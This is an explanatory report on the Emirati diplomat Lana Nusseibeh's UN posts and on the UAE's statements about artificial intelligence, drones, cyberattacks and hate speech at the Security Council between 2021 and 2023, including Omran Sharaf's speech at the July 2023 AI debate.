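# Lana Nusseibeh and the UAE's statements on artificial intelligence at the United Nations

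## Lana Nusseibeh's posts and who speaks for the UAE on AI

Lana Nusseibeh is an Emirati diplomat who represented the United Arab Emirates at the United Nations in New York from September 2013 to April 2024 and became a Minister of State in September 2025. She has been a candidate for UN Secretary-General since October 2026. Over the same years, Emirati officials have regularly raised artificial intelligence in their diplomacy. They have spoken about it in the Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security; in the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote; and at informal meetings connected with both.

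Nusseibeh gave only some of the UAE's speeches on AI at the United Nations. People sometimes link her with the country's speech at the Security Council's first debate on AI, on 18 July 2023, but Omran Sharaf, an assistant minister from the foreign ministry in Abu Dhabi, delivered it. The mistake is easy to make because she was then the UAE's ambassador and led its delegation in the Council. Avoiding it requires knowing who held which post when, and what a diplomat's role is when she reads out a government statement.

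### Nusseibeh's career

A country's ambassador to the UN in New York is formally called its Permanent Representative. Nusseibeh presented her credentials, the letter by which a government accredits its envoy, in September 2013, according to the United Nations' short official biography, *H.E. Ambassador Lana Nusseibeh*. Much of her work in the first years concerned how the UN itself is run. She co-chaired a working group on the General Assembly's procedures in 2016 and 2017, and then the long-running talks on Security Council reform. Her closest work to technology policy was in 2015, when she co-facilitated the ten-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in 2003 and 2005 on internet access and governance.

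By the end of 2021, Nusseibeh was both the UAE's Permanent Representative to the United Nations and its Assistant Minister for Political Affairs. *President issues Federal Decree granting Lana Zaki Nusseibeh rank of Minister* (2021), a notice from the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists her in both posts. During the period most relevant to this report, she was therefore an envoy who received instructions from Abu Dhabi and a senior official in the ministry that issued them.

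The UAE held one of the Security Council's ten elected seats in 2022 and 2023. Nusseibeh led its delegation and was President of the Council in March 2022 and June 2023 (the presidency rotates every month). In 2023 she also chaired the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee, as the foreign ministry confirmed in *UAE Calls on International Community to Address the Root Causes of Intolerance* (2023). All 15 Council members sit on this committee, which monitors how states carry out the counter-terrorism duties the Council imposed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

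Nusseibeh left New York in April 2024. According to the ministry's farewell notice, *Ambassador Lana Nusseibeh Ends Tenure as Permanent Representative of the UAE* (2024), she returned to Abu Dhabi and continued as Assistant Minister for Political Affairs and Envoy of the Minister of Foreign Affairs. She was still Assistant Minister for Political Affairs a year later, when she met Kenya's foreign minister.

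On 9 September 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, made her a Minister of State, announcing the appointment through the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid names Lana Nusseibeh and Saeed Al Hajeri as Ministers*. The Gulf News editor Jay Hilotin, in *Lana Nusseibeh, the UAE's nominee for UN Secretary General*, described her brief as covering the UN and the European Union. She took her oath of office only in late October, as the UAE President's website reported in *Before UAE President three ministers take their constitutional oaths to office* (2025). By then she had already given the UAE's speech, which included a line on AI, in the General Assembly's annual debate. The heading of the United Nations web page for that speech wrongly gives her title as "Minister for Foreign Affairs", a post then held by Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan. The summary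 lower down the page has her correct title.

The UAE nominated her for Secretary-General on 21 October 2026, according to the state-run Emirates News Agency's *UAE formally nominates Lana Nusseibeh for United Nations Secretary-General* (2026). Gulf News reported in *UAE's Lana Nusseibeh enters race to become next UN Secretary-General* that she had taken a leave of absence from her ministerial post. AFP wrote that she had stepped down, in an interview published by Al-Monitor as *UAE candidate says her 'bridge builder' skills make her the woman* (2026), though the photo caption also describes her as on leave. In the Security Council's tenth informal poll on 30 November, one of the five permanent members still opposed her, down from three. Any permanent member can veto a candidate, and the race remained deadlocked, as The Straits Times reported in *Nusseibeh gains ground but UN chief race remains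 deadlocked* (2026).

### What a national statement is evidence of

When a diplomat speaks from a country's seat at the UN, the speech is a national statement. Officials at the mission or in the capital usually draft it, and the capital approves it or at least decides the position it takes. The speaker may be the ambassador, a deputy, or a visiting minister. The UAE Mission to the UN puts the country before the speaker on its website. Each speech's title names the country and the meeting, as in *UAE Statement at the UN Security Council Meeting*, and the speaker's name appears underneath, after the words "Delivered by".

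The word "I" in such a speech can mislead, because it refers to the ambassador in her official capacity, and another ambassador reading the same text would also have said it. Nusseibeh spoke for the UAE on 1 December 2023, when the Security Council voted to close the UN's political mission in Sudan. The text that the UAE Mission to the UN published opens with "I would like to thank the United Kingdom". In the next sentence she says "I" again, but passes on "the United Arab Emirates' thanks and appreciation" to the Sudan mission's staff.

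A national statement is therefore good evidence of the UAE's policy on the day, or at least of what the government wanted other states to think its policy was. It is weaker evidence of the speaker's own views, because an ambassador who privately disagreed with a paragraph would ordinarily still read it out.

Nusseibeh very likely helped shape positions that other ambassadors would simply have received. She was an assistant minister as well as an ambassador, and the foreign ministry's farewell notice credited her with driving several resolutions through the Council, including Resolution 2686, the June 2023 text on tolerance, hate speech and extremism that the UAE drafted with the United Kingdom. But her portfolio in the ministry was political affairs, and Sharaf was responsible for advanced technology. There is a stronger case for reading her own views into UAE statements on Gaza or Afghanistan,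 both of which the ministry named among the priorities of her tenure, than into those on AI.

She has also spoken at the UN in roles where she did not represent the UAE. According to the foreign ministry's account of the UN's Counter-Terrorism Week in June 2023, Salem Al Zaabi, an adviser to the foreign minister, led the UAE's delegation and delivered its statement in the general debate. Nusseibeh, as chair of the Counter-Terrorism Committee, co-chaired a discussion of current and emerging threats with Albania's mission and met the delegations of Iraq and Russia. A committee chair acts for all the members, so her remarks in that role are not automatically UAE policy. The same is true of the President of the Council, who by custom announces the change of role before speaking for his or her own country.

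As a candidate for Secretary-General, Nusseibeh speaks for herself in a way that she does not when she delivers a national statement. Gulf News reported that she told governments in October 2026 that she would serve by "speaking frankly with every government and answering to none". But she still has reason to be cautious. She needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto, so she has little to gain from expressing a sharp opinion on any subject.

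### Formal meetings and Arria-formula meetings

How firmly a speech can be attributed to a person depends a good deal on the kind of meeting. At a formal meeting, the Security Council sits under its President, follows an agreed agenda and can adopt resolutions. UN staff produce a verbatim record, the official transcript, which lists each speech under the speaker's surname and country. If the speaker used Arabic, the English version is a translation and is marked as one. The record of the 18 July 2023 debate lists the UAE's speech under Sharaf's name, so there need be no argument about who gave it.

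An Arria-formula meeting is an informal gathering of Council members that one or more of them convene. It is named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador, who started the practice in 1992 so that members could hear a witness to the war in Bosnia without the formalities of an official session. Attendance is optional, and the hosts can invite experts, campaigners and states that are not on the Council. The meeting adopts no decisions, and the UN makes no verbatim record of it. The remaining record consists of any texts that delegations publish, in whatever form they choose, and sometimes a video.

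One of these texts, an early UAE statement on AI, comes from an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies and international security that China convened in May 2021. The UAE, then hoping for a Security Council seat, co-hosted the meeting with Egypt, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa. Its speaker said technology could be "a peace enabler, but also a disruptor", and cited UN programmes that were using AI tools to support peace negotiations in countries at war as an example of enabling peace. The speaker added that the UAE would co-host a panel later that day with Switzerland, Mexico and the UN's political department on AI and other technologies in mediation and humanitarian aid. The speaker ended by saying the UAE hoped to make the subject a priority "from within the Security Council next year".

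The copy of the statement on the website of the UAE Mission to the UN has no "Delivered by" line. The speaker uses "I" throughout and addresses China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, as a colleague, which would fit Nusseibeh or a deputy about equally well. Based on that text alone, the statement can be attributed to the UAE, but attributing it to Nusseibeh would be a guess.

### The other Emirati speakers on AI

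Sharaf is Assistant Minister for Advanced Science and Technology at the foreign ministry. He is an engineer who previously directed the Emirates Mars Mission, which put a probe into orbit around Mars in February 2021. The UAE sent him to represent it at the Council's July 2023 meeting on AI, which was part of his portfolio. Governments often send a specialist official to a specialised debate, and the choice need not imply anything about the ambassador.

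Omar Al Olama is Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, and since 2020 his portfolio has also included the digital economy and remote work. He is a cabinet member rather than a diplomat and works mainly on AI policy inside the UAE, so he can speak with direct authority about what the government does at home, while an ambassador can only report it.

Mohamed Abushahab, who had earlier been Nusseibeh's deputy in New York, succeeded her there. He presented his credentials to Secretary-General António Guterres on 15 April 2024, according to the foreign ministry's notice, *Ambassador Mohamed Abushahab Appointed Permanent Representative of the UAE to the UN* (2024). The final months of negotiation on the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology and AI that UN member states adopted in September 2024, came after that date. In texts from those months, "the UAE's ambassador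 to the UN" therefore refers to Abushahab.

### The credentials that UAE speakers repeat

Emirati speakers on AI tend to introduce their country in the same way, by saying that it appointed a minister for AI in 2017, has a National AI Strategy running to 2031, and, with Switzerland, proposed the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

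Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid made Al Olama minister for artificial intelligence in a cabinet reshuffle in October 2017, when such a title was a novelty anywhere. The speaker at the 2021 Arria-formula meeting offered the appointment as proof that AI was "a priority file for us". The appointment does show that the government took an early interest in AI, but it doesn't show other states which rules, if any, the UAE would want for the technology.

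The UAE cabinet adopted the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031 in 2019. Most of its eight objectives are about economic growth and public services: attracting AI companies, using AI in government, training workers, bringing in researchers, and supplying the data and infrastructure that would make the country a test bed. The eighth is to ensure strong governance and effective regulation. In 2021 the UAE's speaker mentioned the economic benefits of digital technology but named only the eighth objective, linking it to cybersecurity and to preventing gaps "in the global architecture". The citation was accurate and natural for diplomats discussing security, but a listener who knew the strategy only from that speech would have thought it was more about regulation than it is.

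Guterres set up the panel in July 2018 as an advisory group, co-chaired by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and the Alibaba founder Jack Ma. In its June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, the panel recommended, among other things, that people remain accountable for the decisions of autonomous systems and that nobody delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. It also urged governments to agree on a global commitment to digital cooperation, an idea Guterres later developed into his proposal for the Global Digital Compact.

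The UAE says that it and Switzerland proposed the panel. The membership is consistent with this account, since an Emirati cabinet minister, Mohammad Al Gergawi, and a former Swiss president, Doris Leuthard, both had seats. But Guterres chose members from many countries, so those two seats do not establish who proposed the panel. Even if the UAE did help propose it, the report would not be UAE policy, because its recommendations came from the panel's members. Only later statements by UAE representatives can show which recommendations the UAE supports.

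## Her statements on terrorism, cyberattacks and hate speech, 2021 to 2023

In her speeches of 2022 and 2023, Nusseibeh usually brought up AI while discussing terrorists' use of drones, attacks on computer networks, or extremist material online. She spoke most fully about AI at a Security Council meeting in May 2022. The UAE had made some of the same points a year earlier.

### An unsigned statement, May 2021

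Nusseibeh may have given the UAE's unsigned statement to the Arria-formula meeting of 17 May 2021. The programme in the UAE Mission to the UN's *Technology as a Peace Enabler* (2021) lists her for introductory remarks at a related panel on AI and mediation later that day, but this does not prove that she spoke at the Arria-formula meeting.

In the text from the UAE Mission to the UN, the speaker was most concerned about terrorist groups using social media to spread hatred and find recruits. The speaker presented this as the view from the Middle East and mentioned two centres that work against the danger. The UAE founded the Sawab Center with the United States to answer the online propaganda of Da'esh, also known as Islamic State. Hedayah, an international centre in the UAE, works against violent extremism more widely. As an example of technology used for good, the speaker described a UN team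 that had used new tools to collect evidence of Da'esh's crimes against the Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was among the expected briefers, according to *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. The UAE's speaker did not mention weapons, but Nusseibeh began her remarks with them a year later.

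### Drones and a digital emblem, May 2022

As president of the Security Council in May 2022, the United States called a formal meeting on technology and security for 23 May. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9039th meeting* (2022), lists "Mrs. Nusseibeh" for the UAE, and the UAE mission's text also names her.

Nusseibeh began with how quickly Google had gone from a garage to everyone's phone, and asked the Council to imagine the same speed "on the nefarious side of technology". She said terrorist groups might soon send swarms of drones with facial recognition and other AI features across a border, and nobody would be able to attribute the attack to a state or an armed group. She asked how states would respond lawfully and in accordance with international humanitarian law, which limits how parties to a war may fight.

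She left this difficult question open. Under the UN Charter, a state may defend itself by force against an armed attack, but it has to direct that force at somebody. If a neighbouring government sent the drones, the victim knows where to direct its response. If an armed group launched them from the neighbour's territory, governments disagree about whether the victim may strike there without the neighbour's consent. If nobody knows who sent them, the victim has no lawful target. Humanitarian law does not solve this problem, because it governs how the parties to a conflict behave, and here one party is unknown.

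AI can make drone attacks harder to trace, because a swarm that needs no pilot can fly without a radio link for investigators to follow. Attackers can also avoid being identified by using commercial parts and a remote launch site.

In January 2022 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, had killed three people in Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles. They claimed responsibility for the attack, so the UAE did not face the difficulty in Nusseibeh's scenario.

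Nusseibeh talked about AI weapons only in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors, meaning armed groups, companies and other bodies that are not governments. She left out weapons held by armies, although Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, had just reminded the Council that Guterres wanted international law to prohibit machines that can kill without human involvement. Such a ban would apply first of all to armies.

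She then made five points, starting with extremist content online. She said technology companies were using AI-based detection tools and human moderators to remove it, but that "business as usual is clearly not enough", and she wanted companies and governments to speed up new rules. She also insisted that the problem was not limited to developing countries, since the internet had radicalised people who went on to attack religious and ethnic minorities in Europe and the United States. Her second point was that false stories about peacekeepers and relief workers put them in danger. She recommended fact-checking, labels on information, media literacy campaigns and rules from the private sector, and welcomed suggestions that the UN build its own capacity.

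Nanjala Nyabola, a digital rights researcher who also briefed the Council that morning, had told it that governments passed at least 40 social media laws between 2020 and 2021, citing the UN's human rights office. She said many of the laws defined harm so broadly that officials routinely used them first against journalists and critics. Nusseibeh called the briefings "insightful" but did not say how new rules on extremist content would avoid such misuse.

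Third, Nusseibeh suggested that states start considering a "digital emblem" for medical and humanitarian networks, with accountability for anyone who violated the networks' protection. A red cross on a hospital roof shows soldiers that the law protects the building, but the hospital's servers have no equivalent mark.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already been working on the idea with research institutions since 2020, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. The milestones listed there came through bodies other than the Security Council. In October 2024, the states party to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement adopted a resolution encouraging the ICRC to continue this work. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, set up a working group that began in July 2025.

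The emblem would be a cryptographic signature that identifies a protected system to anyone who checks. ICRC advisers D'Cunha and Vignati (2026) set out two requirements for it in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*. No central body should control who displays it, and an attacker must be able to look for it without alerting the system's owner, just as a soldier can see a red cross through binoculars without the hospital knowing. They also stress that the emblem is not a security tool. Deleting patient data in a war is already illegal, and an attacker willing to break the law can ignore the signature.

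On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype developed with the university ETH Zurich. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, testing will take several more years, and states will have to write the emblem into law, either by amending an annex to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions or by negotiating a new protocol. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that writing it into law would oblige states to act against misuse of the emblem, such as an army putting it on its own servers. Nusseibeh, however, had asked for accountability for attacks on the networks, which depends on identifying the attacker.

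The ICRC's director-general, Pierre Krähenbühl, acknowledged at the launch that no recognised digital emblem existed yet, as La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reported. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, has scheduled a technical report on the subject for January 2028, according to its work programme, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. The work's named supporters are the ICRC, Saudi Arabia, Broadcom and Microsoft.

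In her fourth point, Nusseibeh returned to drones, saying that models on open sale could now fly faster and further, carry more, and use AI "to operate without manual control". As an example, she said that on 3 March 2020 the Houthis had sent an unmanned boat full of explosives at an oil tanker off Yemen. Arab News' *UN Security Council explores pros and cons of new digital technologies* (2022) quoted this passage at length. The attack is good evidence that armed groups use unmanned weapons, but weaker support for her warning about AI, because by her own account somebody was steering the boat by remote control.

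She compared the situation to a "Hobbesian state of nature", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's picture of life without government, and said that a lack of regulation only encouraged proliferation. She asked governments to coordinate better, train one another and share good practice, but did not propose a treaty or any limit on sales.

The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee later took a similar approach to the subject. At a meeting in India in October 2022, it announced that it would draft guidance on terrorists' use of new technologies. In December 2023, the last month of Nusseibeh's year as chair, it adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles, a non-binding text that advises states on preventing, detecting and disrupting terrorist use of drones.

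Her last point was that AI, predictive analytics, digital cash transfers and blockchain could help aid agencies prepare for crises and respond faster. Earlier in the speech, she described how forecasts of drought in Somalia let the UN and its partners act early, so families kept access to water and children stayed in school. She credited this to "the latest technologies and data" but did not say whether these included AI.

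She also warned that many people did not share in these benefits. About 37 per cent of the world's population, almost 3 billion people, had never used the internet. In the least developed countries, only 19 per cent of women were online, compared with 31 per cent of men.

### Cyberattacks and international law, May 2023

On 25 May 2023, Albania and the United States held an Arria-formula meeting on cyber threats. This time the mission published the UAE's statement under Nusseibeh's name.

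Nusseibeh argued that international law already applies to what states do online. She listed the UN Charter, the laws of armed conflict, and the principles of sovereignty, state responsibility and non-interference in other states' affairs. On this view, an army that disables a hospital's computers in wartime breaks the law just as it would if it sent soldiers to cut the hospital's power.

States had accepted the general principle at the UN years before, but they disagree about how to apply it. D'Cunha and Vignati describe two of the disputes: whether data counts as an "object" that the law protects from attack, and whether an operation that only stops a system from working is an "attack". Nusseibeh took no side on either. She called for "further norms and mechanisms" because talks at the UN had fallen far behind the technology.

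Her one specific suggestion was cautious. She said the UAE "would see value in considering" an accountability framework for cyberattacks, including guidance on how governments should publicly attribute them. A government that blames a state or group for an attack often relies on intelligence it won't publish, and other governments must decide whether to believe it. Agreed practice on what to disclose could make such accusations easier to judge, but it would not settle who is right, and Nusseibeh did not say who would. The proposal addresses the difficulty in her drone scenario, where no one can hold an attacker to account until someone has identified it.

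The wider legal discussion has moved slowly. A permanent UN forum on the security of information technology held its first substantive session in July 2026. There, the ICRC urged states to strengthen their shared understanding of how humanitarian law applies to cyber operations, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026).

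Nusseibeh's other concern was non-state attackers. She said terrorist groups and others had recently hit the UAE with phishing, ransomware, and floods of traffic meant to knock websites offline. The attacks had affected banks and disrupted government services and health care. She recommended closer work with private companies, training for state institutions and, where appropriate, shared intelligence.

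Nusseibeh mentioned AI mainly as an example of the UAE's own good conduct. She gave the country's motto for AI as "Building a Responsible Artificial Intelligence Nation", or BRAIN. The motto is about what the UAE does at home, and it does not specify what "responsible" requires. She gave some indication by mentioning an ethics toolkit and the use of machine learning to track climate change and water depletion.

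She also welcomed efforts by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and others to develop global standards or codes of conduct for AI. She said agreed standards would help stop AI from reproducing real-world bias and discrimination. UNESCO's member states had adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. It includes a provision that nobody should use AI systems for mass surveillance or social scoring. Nusseibeh supported the effort in general, so her statement does not commit the UAE to any particular clause of the recommendation.

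### Resolution 2686 and free expression, June 2023

On 14 June, during the UAE's presidency of the Council, Nusseibeh introduced the resolution on tolerance that the UAE had drafted with the United Kingdom. All 15 members voted in favour.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2686 (2023)* begins with the finding that hate speech, racism and "acts of extremism" can help to start, worsen or restart wars. The Council urges states to condemn violence, hate speech and extremism "motivated by discrimination", in keeping with international law and the right to free expression. It also encourages religious leaders, media and social media platforms to speak out, and asks states to teach tolerance in schools. These paragraphs create no penalties or new legal duties for governments.

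Resolution 2686 makes firmer requests of the UN itself. It asks peacekeeping and political missions to monitor hate speech, racism and acts of extremism that harm peace, and to include them in their regular reports. It also asks the Secretary-General to alert the Council quickly to threats of this kind. A year later, Security Council Report's *Briefing on the Implementation of Resolution 2686* (2024) said that he appeared to have sent no such alerts. But the UN's meeting summary, *Intolerance, Hate Speech Often Very Cause of Wars, Conflicts*, records that peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were monitoring hate speech and that the Council had dealt with the issue in seven further resolutions.

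The negotiations had been difficult, largely because the drafters wrote "extremism" instead of the usual UN term, "violent extremism". Brazil, France, Malta, Switzerland and the United States objected that governments could use the broader term against peaceful critics, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing on “The Values of Human Fraternity”* (2023). The UAE and the UK answered that the purpose was to deal with extremism before it turned violent.

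They made concessions. An early draft, quoted in Middle East Eye's *UAE-backed UN resolution sparks concerns over use of ‘extremism’*, referred to "all manifestations of extremism"; the final version says "acts of extremism" instead. They also added the reference to free expression. France voted for the text but said it contained "a conception of extremism which is potentially liberticide". Switzerland wanted the word to describe "actions and not ideas", according to the UN's summary of the vote, *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2686 (2023)* (2023).

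Nusseibeh defended the resolution on 19 June, at an event that Morocco and the UN's genocide prevention office held for the International Day for Countering Hate Speech. She said that digital technologies created "echo chambers" in which false information spread further and faster, and cited a survey in which 75 per cent of UN peacekeepers called such information a direct threat to their safety. Neither her remarks nor the resolution mentioned AI. The UAE linked AI to hate speech only in December 2023, when it organised a meeting on the subject with Albania.

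She said that countering hate speech does not limit freedom of expression and that nobody should fear it, explaining that she meant countering it in a way that respects human rights law. With that condition her claim is defensible but not quite accurate, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on free expression, obliges its parties to limit expression by banning incitement to hatred. The important question is whether the limit is narrow and necessary. Switzerland regretted that the resolution did not refer to the Covenant, which the UAE has not joined. The resolution instead cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not a treaty.

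Her summaries of the resolution were also looser than its text. On 19 June she said it urged states to condemn "hate speech and extremism", omitting the words "motivated by discrimination". In a comment in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Concludes Second UN Security Council Presidency with 7 Resolutions Adopted* (2023), she described it as addressing "all forms of extremism", which is close to the wording the drafters had given up.

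Human rights advocates thought even the final wording was too loose. Jordan Street of Saferworld, a peacebuilding charity, said that a state could use and abuse the term as it wished. Just Security's *New UN Security Council Resolution on “Human Fraternity” Raises Human Rights Concerns* pointed out that the UAE itself was still holding at least 60 rights defenders and dissidents as a "terrorist threat", many of whom had finished their sentences.

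Critics have made similar complaints about the UAE's speech laws. Its 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime makes it an offence to post material that would reduce public confidence in the authorities. A group of organisations called the law a severe threat to free expression in Access Now's *Joint statement on the UAE’s adoption of Federal Decree Law No. 34*. In October 2023, four months after the Council's vote, the UAE enacted a law against discrimination, hatred and extremism. It defines extremism as action motivated by ideas or values that would, among other things, "disrupt public order", according to MENA Rights Group's *The UAE's dangerous Extremism Law* (2026). The law also bars people from invoking free expression to defend statements that incite blasphemy. A court can send offenders to a "counselling centre" if it thinks they may offend again, and the law sets no maximum stay.

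The UAE argues that waiting for violence means acting too late. Salem Al Zaabi, the foreign minister's adviser, made this argument at the UN that June, calling for action on intolerance "before these behaviors escalate to acts of terrorism" (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The UAE government's page *Law on combatting rumours and cybercrimes* presents the cybercrime law as a way to protect privacy and combat fraud, hacking and fake news. The British delegate, James Kariuki, defended the resolution by pointing out that every measure under it must comply with human rights law.

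Kariuki was right about the text, but it gives each government wide latitude to judge its own compliance. The UAE's law of October 2023, for example, defines extremism to include peaceful speech that the authorities consider disruptive. France, Switzerland and the United States had warned about this use of the word. The resolution did not cause the law, which replaced a similar one from 2015.

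## The 2023 Security Council meetings on AI, where Omran Sharaf spoke

Omran Sharaf spoke for the UAE when the Security Council first debated AI, on 18 July 2023. The cover of the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), lists "Mr. Sharaf" for the United Arab Emirates. The UAE Mission to the UN (2023) also named him as the speaker in a press release that day. The caption to UN Photo's *Security Council Meets on Artificial Intelligence* places him in the chamber just before the meeting began, with Mohamed Abushahab, then the UAE's deputy ambassador.

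Nusseibeh was still the ambassador, but she did not speak at the meeting. The cover of the record names only Sharaf for the UAE, although it names both people who sat in the United Kingdom's seat. She may have been in the room for part of the two hours, since the record does not track attendance.

The UK held the presidency that month and was preparing to host an AI safety summit that autumn. It wanted Council members to discuss how AI might affect peace and security, according to Security Council Report's preview of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Secretary-General António Guterres briefed the Council first, followed by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

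### Sharaf's four points

Sharaf's first point was that states should agree on rules for AI "before it is too late". He wanted the rules to include mechanisms to stop AI tools from promoting hatred, misinformation and disinformation, which can feed extremism and make conflicts worse. He said international law should guide the use of AI, though states might need new ways of applying its principles. He did not describe these mechanisms or say whether the rules should be binding.

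Clark had told the Council that morning that there were no standards for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety, and that regulation would fail if it began with grand ideas and no way to measure anything. A government that wants to stop AI tools from promoting hatred therefore needs a test that a system can fail and someone with the authority to run it.

Second, Sharaf said AI should help build peace. It could search large amounts of data to detect terrorist activity in real time, or predict how climate change might affect security. He added that it could make governments less likely to blame the wrong party for an attack and help keep responses in conflicts proportionate. He acknowledged that people could also use AI to target critical infrastructure or to invent stories that incite violence.

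In May 2022 Nusseibeh had warned that AI would make attacks harder to trace, whereas Sharaf hoped it would make them easier to trace. Both could be right, because investigators can use AI to compare malicious code, or the parts of a crashed drone, with those from earlier attacks, and attackers can use it to vary their methods.

His remark about proportionality, the closest he came to discussing military uses of AI, is harder to assess. In the law of war, a commander must weigh the civilian harm expected from an attack against its military advantage. Software may help estimate how many people are in a building, but it cannot determine how much their lives should count against the value of the target. Malta's ambassador, Vanessa Frazier, told the same meeting that machines cannot make human-like decisions of this kind. Sharaf may have meant only that commanders would have better information,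 or been thinking of the separate rule that limits how much force a state can use in self-defence.

His third point was that AI should not reproduce real-world biases, especially those against women, girls and people with disabilities. He said only that "we" must ensure AI is inclusive, while Switzerland's ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, explained that a system trained on prejudiced or unrepresentative data would give the Council bad advice, and held developers and users responsible for preventing this.

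Finally, he warned against AI regulation so heavy that it hinders innovation. He argued that emerging countries depend on research for their growth and need flexible rules. There is a good case for this, because strict rules can protect the companies that are already ahead. A large company can afford paperwork and testing that may be too much for a small laboratory.

The first and fourth points are compatible if the international rules are few. States could ban a short list of dangerous uses and leave the rest to national law. But hatred and disinformation are awkward to put on such a list, because governments disagree about where to draw the line, as the negotiations over Resolution 2686 had shown a month earlier. Leniency towards some countries also weakens the rules for everyone. Guterres had just pointed out that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world almost without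 trace, so somebody could use a model built under light rules in one country to produce propaganda about another.

Sharaf did not say which countries he counted as "emerging", or whether the UAE was one of them. The UAE is a rich country, and in May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had released Falcon 40B, a language model that anyone could download. Flexible rules would have suited the UAE as a developer of AI, whether or not they helped poorer countries.

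### Was AI outpacing Moore's law?

To explain why governments were falling behind, Sharaf said that computing power had doubled every 18 months "since the dawn of the computer age", in line with Moore's law, but that AI was now developing faster. Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The 18-month figure is a popular variant that refers to performance.

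In the mission's text, Sharaf follows this with "Not anymore." The passage is very close to the subheading of Discover Magazine's *AI Machines Have Beaten Moore's Law Over The Last Decade*, and whoever drafted the speech may have worked from that article. The article describes a 2022 study in which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated how much computation was used to train 123 milestone AI systems. The amount doubled every 17 to 29 months until 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every four to nine months after that.

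Sharaf therefore had good evidence in 2023, provided that "AI development" meant the computation used in training. The trend has continued since then. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Doubling every 18 months would be growth of only about 1.6 times a year. Growth in the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from about six times a year in 2023 to 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is still well above Moore's law.

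His claim does not hold for the chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The uncertainty range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes both versions of Moore's law.

Most of the additional growth comes from spending. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and multiplying this by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in value for money gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in computation. (The figures cover different years, so the match is only rough.)

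This matters for Sharaf's argument about emerging countries because cheaper chips help every buyer, but when growth depends on spending, the richest companies and countries move further ahead. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, told the July meeting that computing power, electricity, data and skills were unevenly distributed. For most poor countries, the cost of hardware is probably a bigger obstacle than strict regulation. Sharaf called for equal access to AI but did not suggest how to pay for it.

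### What other speakers wanted

Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. He also wanted states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning lethal weapons that operate without human control. Sharaf urged states to take up Guterres's call for rules but did not mention the proposed body or the treaty.

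China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted people to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments" and said that autonomous machines must not kill. He did not explain who would decide on a pause, or how it would apply to software that thousands of people had already copied. He also wanted each country to be free to regulate AI according to its own conditions. Sharaf made a similar request in December, but he did not talk about pausing AI.

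Gonçalves said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor it. The United Nations press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, omits this condition and has him noting that such evidence already exists, but the verbatim record is the better source. A treaty can take years to negotiate, so under his proposal the evidence might come too late. Ecuador's ambassador wanted a legally binding framework without waiting for proof.

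Some members doubted that the Council should lead on AI. Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, argued that AI was mostly a civilian technology and would have its greatest effects in peacetime, so he preferred the General Assembly for long-term discussion. Ghana's representative agreed that the Council should not be the only body to discuss AI.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, went further and called the link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial". He had asked an AI system about the link and read out its answer, which did little to support his view because it listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible dangers. He objected more firmly to any supranational body overseeing AI. He wanted governments to lead on regulation and to reach international agreements as equals.

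Sharaf thanked the UK for bringing AI to the Council and did not question whether the subject belonged there. But he did not propose any institution, and he did not respond to Yi Zeng's suggestion that the Council set up a working group on AI. The UK, which had called the meeting, did not propose a new UN body either.

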